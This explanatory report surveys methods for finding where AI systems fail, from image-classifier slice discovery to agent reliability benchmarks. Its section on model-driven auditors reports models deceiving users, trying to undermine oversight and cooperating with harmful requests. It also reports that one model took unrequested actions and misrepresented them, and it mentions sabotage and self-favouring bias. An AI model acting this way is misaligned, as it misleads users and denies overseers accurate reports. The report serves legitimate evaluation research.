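If the recorded attributes don't identify the group in which a system fails, a tester has to start from the errors, the content of the test cases, or guesses about what might go wrong. Any pattern the tester finds is only a suspicion until they check it on other cases.

### Reading the errors

The simplest method is to look at every error. A reviewer writes down the probable cause of each one, merges similar causes into categories and counts the errors in each category. The reviewer also has to check the labels, because some apparent errors are correct answers.

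Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every mistake that a few top models made on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In the version they used, a photo can have several correct labels, and the best models were right more than 97% of the time. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were actually correct, and about 40% were obviously wrong. The researchers collected 68 obvious errors into a separate test for future models. A score on that test can show progress, but it doesn't measure the error rate for any kind of photo, because the researchers chose photos that models had already got wrong.

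It gets easier to examine a system's errors one by one as the system improves. A system that fails on 1% of a million cases makes 10,000 errors, which is too many to study closely. At 0.01% it makes 100, and the best result in NIST's 2019 face search test left only 58 errors.

As with injured faces in NIST's test, counting failures alone does not give an error rate. A reviewer who suspects that glare causes errors also needs to count how many photos have glare in a random sample of those the system got right.

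Sorting varied errors also takes a long time. To build the benchmark described in *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three senior researchers studied the errors five models made when locating objects in about 12,000 images. They wrote 42 descriptions of recurring failures, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the descriptions.

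### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery is an automatic search for slices with high error when no group labels exist. It has four steps:

1. Represent each case as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar vectors.
2. Group cases that have similar content and the same kind of error.
3. Describe each group in words.
4. Check on new cases whether the system really fails more often when the description applies.

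*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated the first three steps. For photos, it gets its vectors from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP also turns text into vectors, placing a photo close to phrases that describe it. For chest X-rays, the researchers trained similar models on scans and radiologists' reports.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every case belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has its own typical content, labels and predictions. The software looks for the slices that make the observed data most probable, by maximising:

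sum over cases i of log [ sum over slices j of P(j) × P(zᵢ given j) × P(yᵢ given j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ given j)^γ ]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(j) | The share of all cases that belong to slice j |
| P(zᵢ given j) | How well the content of case i, as described by its vector z, fits slice j |
| P(yᵢ given j) | How common the case's correct label is in slice j |
| P(ŷᵢ given j) | How common the model's prediction for the case is in slice j |
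| γ | How much labels and predictions count compared with content |

Suppose a model classifies an X-ray of a collapsed lung as normal. Two slices, A and B, are the same size and contain the same mix of labels. The content of the X-ray fits B 1.5 times as well as A, but the model classifies 80% of the cases in A as normal and 10% of those in B. If γ is 0, only content counts, and the X-ray has a 40% chance of belonging to A. If γ is 1, the chance is 84%, and if γ is 10, it is almost 100%.

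Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. They had found that adding the size of the error to the vector as one more number often failed, because the numbers describing the content outweighed it. A higher γ produces slices with more errors, but the cases in a slice may have less in common.

Domino's software starts with slices in which almost every case has the same label and the same prediction. It then alternates between estimating which slice each case belongs to and updating the slices. It fits 25 slices, including some in which the model does well, and keeps those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. A slice with equal numbers of misses and false alarms would not stand out on this measure, but the high γ makes such a slice unlikely.

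Domino describes a slice by averaging the vectors of its examples, subtracting the average vector for the slice's most common class, and picking the phrase whose vector best matches the result. Without the subtraction, it might describe every slice of bird photos as "bird". For ImageNet, the candidate phrases came from the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia, so Domino could not produce a description that needed any other word.

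### Why a slice needs checking on new cases

A slice discovery algorithm selects cases partly because the model got them wrong, so the error rate in a slice usually overstates the model's error rate on that kind of case. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. An algorithm might return only the 10% it got wrong. The error rate in that slice would be 100%, but the model's true error rate on photos of zebras with people would be 10%.

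To check whether a model is especially weak on photos of zebras with people, a tester should collect such photos without knowing which ones the model got right. If the model's error rate is 10% on these photos and also 10% on all zebra photos, the model is not especially weak on this group.

### Starting from a description

A tester can also write the descriptions first and then look for cases that fit them. GH-ESD, a method proposed by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses a language model to suggest conditions that might cause failures, some from its general knowledge and others from captions of images in the dataset. A second model that can interpret images scores how well each object fits each description, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit gets closer.

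This test confirmed that models had trouble with suitcases that will not close and with dumpsters that look like trucks. It rejected "very distant cars" as a weak group because the errors showed no consistent trend. It was inconclusive for cars mostly hidden by trees because there were too few examples.

GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions, which a language model compared with the experts' list. By this comparison, 74% were relevant to a failure on the list, and together they covered 90% of it. HiBug2, which combines simple tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded", produced 3,666 slices. Of these, 36% were relevant, and together they covered 71% of the list. A tag can record that a bicycle is partly hidden, but not that a person is in front of it.

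The experts' list contains only failures that three people noticed, so it favours suggestions similar to what experts would think of. For accuracy in picking out examples of the listed failures, suggestions from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, those from the dataset alone 0.21, and both together 0.73. The advantage of general knowledge may be smaller for failures that would surprise an expert.

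The descriptions can still help repair a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained a bicycle detector with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by people. Its average precision, a standard score for object detection, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on bicycle photos raised it to 28.6.

### Generating images of rare cases

If a test contains no examples of a rare case, a tester can generate some. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, which does this with a text-to-image model. The tester lists attributes and their possible values, and the software combines the values into sentences such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". It generates several images from each sentence and ranks the combinations by how badly the classifier does on them.

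In the main experiment, combinations of viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background gave 18,720 possible kinds of minivan photo. The researchers tested 1,230 of them, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once. At 16 images of each kind, they needed about 20,000 images instead of the 300,000 needed to test every kind.

One classifier labelled 300 of 1,000 generated images of small orange minivans, seen from behind in a snowy forest, as snowplows. It made no such mistake when Metzen and colleagues changed only one attribute at a time, so a tester who checked colour, weather and viewpoint separately would have missed the problem. They suggest the classifier erred because snowplows are more often orange and photographed in snow, and a rear view would hide any plow.

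The researchers also found 16 real photos that fitted the description. The models they tested labelled between six and eight of these as snowplows. One of them, ConvNeXt-B, had made this mistake on only 1% of the generated images but did so on six of the 16 real ones. The generated images led the researchers to a real weakness, but neither those images nor the 16 hand-picked photos give a reliable estimate of how often it causes errors.

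In a similar experiment with images of people, one model labelled up to 25% of the images in some groups as apes. One of these groups was old African men with long hair. A mistake like this can be worth finding even if the tester cannot say how often it would happen in use.

PromptAttack needs someone to choose the right attributes, and some patterns, such as a particular layout of objects, are hard to put into words. The classifier may also be marked wrong for a correct answer if the image generator draws a pickup truck when asked for a minivan. If the generator cannot draw a certain group of people, the tester learns nothing about how the classifier performs on that group.

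### Tracing errors to concepts

Domino uses a separate model to describe each slice, so a description can fit the images without explaining why the classifier failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size or the background, and then chooses a class from those predictions alone.

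CB-SLICE takes the cases that the model misclassified and identifies the concepts that most affect the model's final answers. It groups the cases by their true and predicted values for those concepts, then describes each group by the concepts that most determine which cases belong to it.

In the Waterbirds dataset, CB-SLICE found a group of landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds after wrongly predicting they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain the errors.

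CB-SLICE can also reveal errors that occur when the model identifies every important concept correctly. In a dataset where the model had to add two digits, the researchers coloured red 90% of the images that showed two 1s. The model recognised both digits in the uncoloured images but often gave the wrong sum. More examples of these uncoloured pairs would probably help, whereas for the landbirds the model needs to recognise size better.

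The table compares three methods on known weak groups, using the same kind of concept bottleneck model for each. The score, precision at 10, is the share of a slice's ten most typical cases that belong to the known group. MetaShift contains photos of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
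| MetaShift | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Two digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

These scores depend heavily on the set-up. In the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Domino scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues changed the data being searched so that birds matched their backgrounds as often as in training. This left few mismatched photos to find, which probably explains much of the difference in scores.

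CB-SLICE also needs much more information than Domino. For Waterbirds, it used 112 labelled features of the birds as well as the background. An operator whose system is not a concept bottleneck model would have to train one for the analysis, and the new model might not fail on the same cases as the original.

### Asking people about selected cases

A person who has noticed a few similar errors may want to find the rest without reading every case. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested a way to do this on online comments used in research on detecting toxic language. A small classifier learns from a few examples which comments belong to a group, or slice. It then selects the comment it classifies with the least confidence, a person says whether it belongs, and the process repeats. The classifier uses the internal activity of Meta's language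 model Llama 3.1 as Llama processes each comment.

On several slices, this method needed only 2% to 10% of the slice labels to do about as well as with all of them. Its best accuracy on a slice called "disagree", based on readers' reactions, was 85.8%, reached with 250 of 12,504 labels. With a simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for slices about identity, such as "female" and "christian", but "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000. The identity slices may have needed fewer labels because comments about the same identity often share words, whereas readers can disagree with comments about almost anything.

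An accuracy of 85.8% may be less impressive than it sounds, because if 80% of comments were outside the slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. The method also needs examples of the slice to start with, so it is better for following up a suspicion than for finding a problem that nobody has noticed.

### Tests with planted slices

Researchers usually test slice discovery by creating a weakness on purpose and checking whether the method finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made some subclasses rare, linked others to a misleading cue and gave others wrong labels. These are three common causes of high error in hidden subclasses.

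Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find. When a misleading cue had caused the weakness, simply sorting cases by label and prediction sometimes worked better than Domino. In the tests on photos, the description Domino ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym 35% to 41% of the time, depending on what had caused the weakness.

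A trained model may have weaknesses besides the planted one, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models whose other errors were random. Plumb and colleagues used simple drawings of shapes, so they could control every feature and confirm that the model had no other weak groups. They trained 100 models to recognise squares, deliberately mislabelling one to three kinds of image, and repeated the test on real photos.

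| Method | Planted slices found in drawings | Planted slices found in real photos |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

All four methods, including Plumb and colleagues' own PlaneSpot, did much worse on real photos than on drawings, even though the researchers used a more lenient standard for success on the photos. The methods also found a smaller share of the slices when a model had several, often because they merged two into one. Most did worse when a slice had a narrower definition, such as "elephants with people" instead of "zebras".

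Planted slices may be easier to find than natural ones. In the drawings, the models were wrong on nearly every image in a planted slice and right on 99% of the other images. In a system that averages a 0.1% error rate, a natural slice with a 10% error rate would be far worse than average, but the system would still get 90% of its cases right.

### Hidden groups in medical images

Bissoto and colleagues tested whether a version of Domino could monitor medical software after release, when the correct diagnoses may not be available. They removed the labels from the mixture model, fitted it to one set of images and used it to assign new images to 15 groups.

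Researchers added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a pattern of bright vertical lines, each of which tended to appear with the disease in the training data. They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Comparing accuracy with and without the lines missed the larger gap that the tag caused. The groups that the software discovered revealed this gap, although it had no record of either mark.

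They then used real images without added marks. In a set of skin lesion photos, they found a group of 738 images on which the model was 5% accurate. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the model must have called about 95% of the benign ones malignant.

The method groups images partly by the model's predictions, so this failure pocket may be less severe than it looks. If few lesions are malignant, a group of images that the model called malignant will be mostly false alarms, whether or not the images look alike. The groups did tend to match the colour and size of the lesions, which suggests that they also reflected image content. To find out how much the content matters, a tester could define a group by visual features alone and measure the model's accuracy on new images from that group.

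The same caution applies to the chest X-ray groups with accuracy below 60%. These groups did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, and some may consist of images on which the model's confidence was low. A hospital could still use such groups to decide which scans a radiologist should check first, even without knowing what the images had in common.

### What people conclude from a slice

Most slice discovery methods leave a person to decide what each slice means. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. Fifteen computer science students who knew some machine learning each looked at 12 sets of 20 photos. Some sets came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of errors. For each set, the students described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

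To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find photos that might fit it, then chose up to 40 that did. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photos of the same object. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
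| Random errors | 35% |
| Slices from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Slices from Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. About two-thirds of the patterns that students saw in random errors were wrong by this standard, which suggests that reading errors by hand can mislead. The 44 descriptions that the researchers could not check may include some of the rarest groups.

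Descriptions that fitted most of the photos in a slice were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. The slice of zebras with people shows how this can happen.

The students also disagreed. Three of them saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. Several students wanted to see more photos, and one wanted to test a description by looking up other photos that fitted it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let people test an idea immediately and should show them examples that contradict it.

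### Failures that slice discovery can miss

Slice discovery cannot find a weak group that is missing from the data. Searching border photos from 2019 would not have revealed that masks cause missed matches, because almost nobody in the photos wore a mask. A tester could have generated photos of people in masks, but would first have had to think of masks as a possible problem.

The vectors may also leave out the feature that causes the errors. In the drawings that Plumb and colleagues used, all four methods were less likely to find a slice if its definition included the position of the square.

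Trying several representations can help find weak groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors generally worked much better than the tested model's own internal vectors. The gap was much smaller when the model relied on a misleading cue, probably because its internal vectors then had to represent that cue.

Very accurate systems leave these methods with few errors to group. If an algorithm sorted NIST's 58 misses into six groups, they would average about ten photos each, and ten photos can easily share a feature by chance. PlaneSpot partly avoids this problem because it groups cases by the model's confidence, so cases the model barely got right also provide information. In face search, a tester could look for patterns among correct matches with low similarity scores, which are far more common than misses. But this would not reveal causes of complete failure, such as software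 picking out the face on a T-shirt instead of the wearer's.

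## Uneven performance in frontier language models and agents

A language model produces text in response to a request. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running code, browsing the web or changing a customer's booking. Frontier models are the most capable general models of their time. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks the system gets right, so, like an average error rate, it can hide failures concentrated in particular groups or conditions.

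Suppose a test has 980 questions in English and 20 in Swahili, and a model answers 95% of the English questions and 40% of the Swahili ones correctly. Its overall score is 93.9%. A tester could find the weakness by scoring the two languages separately. If the test had no Swahili questions, the score would be 95%, and no breakdown of the results would reveal the problem.

A tester needs to know which properties vary within a benchmark and which stay fixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks for agents typically report one accuracy figure from a single run in a fixed environment.

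| What varies in real use | What a typical benchmark does | Possible failure pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Averages over many topics | One branch of mathematics |
| Language | Uses one language, or averages over several | Questions in Swahili |
| Wording | Uses one wording for each task | Requests phrased in an unusual way |
| Number of steps | Mixes short and long tasks | Messages that contain several requests |
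| Tools and memory | Uses one setup | Any other setup |
| Repeated attempts | Runs each task once | Tasks that succeed only some of the time |

### Topic, wording and number of steps

A model's accuracy can differ widely between topics within one subject. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *EvalTree* that on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% accurate at analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. A teacher who chose the model for its overall score would not know that it got about half of these trigonometry problems wrong.

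A weak area may also be much narrower than a topic. In their work on active slice discovery, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also wrongly answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south. The researchers suggest that the model may treat cold places as northern. Two errors aren't enough to establish that, but testers can use them to choose which questions to ask next.

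Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks to study how a task's wording affects accuracy. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer while following a company's rules; the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, then divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording.

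In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy when only the wording changed, averaged over the two benchmarks. The researchers also made the agents' tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. All 15 agents kept more of their accuracy under these failures than when the wording changed, although more severe tool failures might have reversed that result.

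Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page reports that GPT-5.2 completed 67.7% of the airline tasks with the original wording and had a ratio of 0.894, which implies an accuracy of about 60.5% with the paraphrases. With 26 tasks in the test, that gap is only about two tasks, so the pattern across all 15 agents is much stronger evidence.

Paraphrasing the instructions hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because τ-bench's airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action. On GAIA's open-ended tasks, a similar misreading can lead to a completely different web search.

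These paraphrases may understate the problem for some users. GPT-4o writes fluent standard English, so its paraphrases probably don't resemble messages from people who are learning English or who write in a dialect. To measure the failure rate for those people, a tester would need requests they wrote themselves.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks but only about 61% of 50-step tasks. The lower success rate on long tasks would barely change the average score on a benchmark made up mostly of short ones.

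Tests of real agents show a similar decline. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) found that retail tasks requiring more changes to the shop's database were harder. They traced 36 failures to GPT-4o, the best agent at the time, and in 19% of these it handled only part of the request. For example, one customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, but the agent stopped after checking one. Newer models are much more accurate, but Rabanser and colleagues found that all 15 models they tested still did worse on GAIA's harder tasks.

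### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and controls what it remembers between requests. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, shows how much the harness can matter. The player has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games.

In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize also tests models on a standard setup, which can give much lower scores.

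ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so it can reuse earlier work.

The organisation compared the two harnesses using the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It ran the model at six settings for how much reasoning it does before acting:

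| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter harness, but with the Standard harness, the best score was more than three times the worst. The same model solved nearly every game when it kept its earlier reasoning, so most failures on the Standard harness probably came from losing that reasoning, not from an inability to understand the games.

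The Standard harness is useful for comparing models from different developers under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness is useful for measuring how well a model can do with the memory features built for it. A company whose software discards a model's reasoning after every request should expect performance closer to the Standard score.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the attention given to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. Many people had compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large increase. The older score may also have understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, since OpenAI reported that changing two settings tripled its results.

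### Success on every attempt

Most benchmarks run each task once, but a company may need an agent to handle the same kind of request thousands of times. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If pₜ is the chance of success on task t, then:

pass^k = average over tasks of (pₜ)ᵏ

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. But an agent can average 90% without having a 90% chance on each task. The table compares two agents with the same average and includes pass@k, an older measure that requires only one success in k attempts.

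| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success on every task | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The agent with the higher pass^8 is the one whose failures are concentrated in particular tasks. A high pass^k therefore shows that an agent's past successes are a good guide to which tasks it will complete next time, not that it works equally well on all tasks. A company could use this agent safely if it could recognise the difficult tasks and give them to staff. With the other agent, it would have to check every result, though a second attempt would usually correct a failure.

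Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o succeeded on 61.2% of attempts at τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%. Its actual pass^8 was just under 25%. That is poor for a customer service agent, but about 12 times higher than 2%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

Failures cluster in this way because some tasks contain a difficulty that remains on every attempt, even though the conversation changes a little. In one task, the customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one and preferred a mains adapter to a battery or a USB cable, so the agent had to find the only suitable lamp in a long list. In another, a rule allowed only one exchange per order, but the agent exchanged the first item before asking about the second.

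Rabanser and colleagues measure the same property with a metric called outcome consistency. They run each task five times, calculate the share of successes, p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents in Princeton's table have similar accuracy, 50.3% and 52.8%, but outcome consistency of 0.55 and 0.73. By these figures, the first would complete the same task twice in a row about 36% of the time and the second about 44%. Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent in the table succeeded only 16.7% of the time, and its consistency was 0.80 mainly because it failed so often.

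The researchers found that accuracy had risen steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability had improved only slightly, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so other agents may behave differently. It also used the least random setting wherever one was available, so the same models may be less consistent in ordinary use.

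One objection to such measures, that a good enough agent would be reliable anyway, is true of an agent that never fails. But two agents that fail equally often can need very different safeguards. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can work with an agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time, but a company that lets it issue refunds unattended probably can't.

### The worst of several answers

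When answers can be partly right, a tester can collect k answers to each question and average the lowest score from each question, instead of counting successes. OpenAI's HealthBench applies this method to medical advice. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it and wrote the criteria for marking answers.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average. It also notes that models remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

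Suppose a model's answers to one question score 0.7 nine times out of ten and 0.1 otherwise. The average is 0.64. A set of 16 answers has an 81% chance of including at least one that scores 0.1, so the average worst-of-16 score is only 0.21. The average worst-of-4 score would be about 0.49. Two worst-of-k scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same k.

Worst-of-k scoring identifies questions that a model usually answers well but sometimes badly. It still averages over questions, so a model that always gives poor advice about one rare disease could have a good score. Finding that weakness requires separate results for each kind of question, and HealthBench divides its conversations into seven themes for this purpose.

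### Whether an agent can identify its own failures

A face search operator can send matches with low similarity scores to a person for review. Agents' results could be screened in a similar way if their confidence predicted their mistakes well. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. They then checked the ratings for calibration (whether they matched the actual success rates) and discrimination (whether successful tasks got higher ratings than failed ones). An agent that gives every task the same rating can be well calibrated, but its ratings don't help a reviewer choose which results to check.

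Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence ratings than failures, has not improved consistently. The most accurate agent in Princeton's table completed 80.0% of tasks, but its AUC for confidence was 0.54, so a random success got a higher rating than a random failure only 54% of the time. Staff who reviewed this agent's least confident results would find only slightly more errors than if they chose results at random.

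### Capability trees

EvalTree is an automatic way to find weak topics in a benchmark. Unlike most slice discovery methods, it groups questions without looking at which ones the model got wrong. It has five steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's details.
2. Software turns each description into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups, then divides those groups again, until each question is on its own.
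4. A language model writes a description of each group by summarising the groups inside it.
5. The software calculates the tested model's accuracy in every group and flags those that are significantly below a chosen level.

The result is a tree, with all the questions at the root and narrower skills on each branch. Suppose the tester sets the accuracy threshold at 60%. The method would flag a branch with 49 correct answers out of 100, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would have less than a 2% chance of doing that badly. It would not flag a branch with 10 correct out of 20, because the chance of that result or worse is about 24%.

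EvalTree tries to flag the narrowest weakness the data support. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic, EvalTree skips "algebra" and examines the branches below it. It flags a branch only if every large enough group inside it is also weak.

Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree in three ways. First, they used one part of a benchmark to find weak skills and measured accuracy on those skills in another part. Accuracy was lower than on the weaknesses that two earlier methods had found. Second, they simulated results with ten planted weaknesses, and EvalTree's list usually matched the whole set more closely than the best lists from the other two methods. Finally, they trained a model on new problems aimed at its weak skills, which raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on problems generated for mathematics in general.

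One weakness of these checks is that a language model decided which questions tested each skill. EvalTree also tests many branches without correcting for the number of tests, so some of its flags will be false discoveries. It suggests using a stricter significance level to allow for this.

A flagged branch may also reveal a fault in the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. On a branch about ethical and inclusive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many requests on this branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. GPT-4's low ranking therefore reflected a disagreement about what a good answer is rather than a weakness in the model.

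### Model-driven auditors

A capability tree can only organise existing questions. Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools from Anthropic, use language models to create new test scenarios. Researchers use Petri to explore a model's behaviour broadly and Bloom to measure how often the model shows a particular behaviour.

To test a model with Petri, a person writes a short instruction, such as one describing a situation in which the model might lie. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools, while the tested model responds. A judge model scores the conversations, and people can read the worst ones. In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions. In their summary, Anthropic researchers reported that the conversations included deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with harmful requests.

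Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the set to 181 instructions. Two auditor models tried each one, producing 362 conversations per tested model. Three judge models scored every conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models available in January 2026. Grok 4 deceived users more than the others. Researchers who read its conversations found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented what it had done.

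That pattern is more useful than Grok 4's average score because a developer can write more scenarios of the same kind and test a correction. The averages are also hard to interpret in absolute terms because, as Anthropic cautions, they depend on how many of the instructions could plausibly lead to each behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

#### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage process for testing a model for a particular behaviour. One model studies a description of the behaviour, and then a model invents scenarios that might produce it. Another model acts out the scenarios with the tested model, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The paper compares 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and encouraging a user's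 delusions.

The validity of Bloom's scores was tested by giving a model hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original in nine cases. In the tenth, which involved self-promotion, the original promoted itself about as often as the altered model.

The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand. The best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked them much as the researchers had, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. The judge and the researchers agreed most on very high and very low scores, which matter most for a cut-off. But the 40 conversations covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so the check gives little evidence of the judge's accuracy on any one of them.

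Repeated runs gave the clearest sign of concentrated failures. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently produced the behaviour and others consistently did not. Scenarios with middling averages varied a lot from run to run. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because five scores can average close to 1 or 10 only if they are all similar. More importantly, many scenarios averaged near the ends of the scale. A model that shows a behaviour in 10% of conversations may therefore show it almost every time in a few situations.

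The choice of auditor also affects the results. For one of the odd behaviours, in which a model became steadily more enthusiastic, most auditors produced a gap of about six points between the altered and original models, but GPT-5 produced a gap of one point. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor failed to create the conditions that bring out the behaviour.

### Safety results in system cards

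Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri scores behaviours such as deception and cooperation with misuse separately, which is more informative than a single safety score.

Each behaviour's score is still an average over scenarios. Suppose a model deceives the user every time in one of Petri's 181 scenarios and never in the others. Its deception rate is 0.55%, the same as a model that deceives about once in 180 conversations in every scenario. The first model has a specific fault that its developer may be able to find and correct, so a system card would be more useful if it also listed the worst scenarios and how often the behaviour occurred in each.

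A safety result may also depend on the settings, so a reader needs to know which setting a reported rate applies to. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported how much four Claude models favour themselves when they judge options that include their own work. Bloom ranked them in the same order, which supports the card's comparison. But when Gupta and colleagues allowed Claude Sonnet 4 more reasoning, its bias fell, most of all between the medium and high settings. With more reasoning, the model increasingly recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

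Rabanser and colleagues break down the airline agents' rule violations by severity and type. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, though the newest models broke fewer rules overall. The researchers left safety out of their combined reliability score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time could still cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

### What carries over from face recognition

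Examining the remaining errors one by one also works well for agents. NIST found that many apparent misses came from tattoos and wrong identity labels, and agent benchmarks have similar faults. Other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On GAIA, Rabanser's team found that their agent had failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet because the harness lacked a piece of software. These failures were real and concentrated in one kind of task, but retraining the model would not have fixed them.

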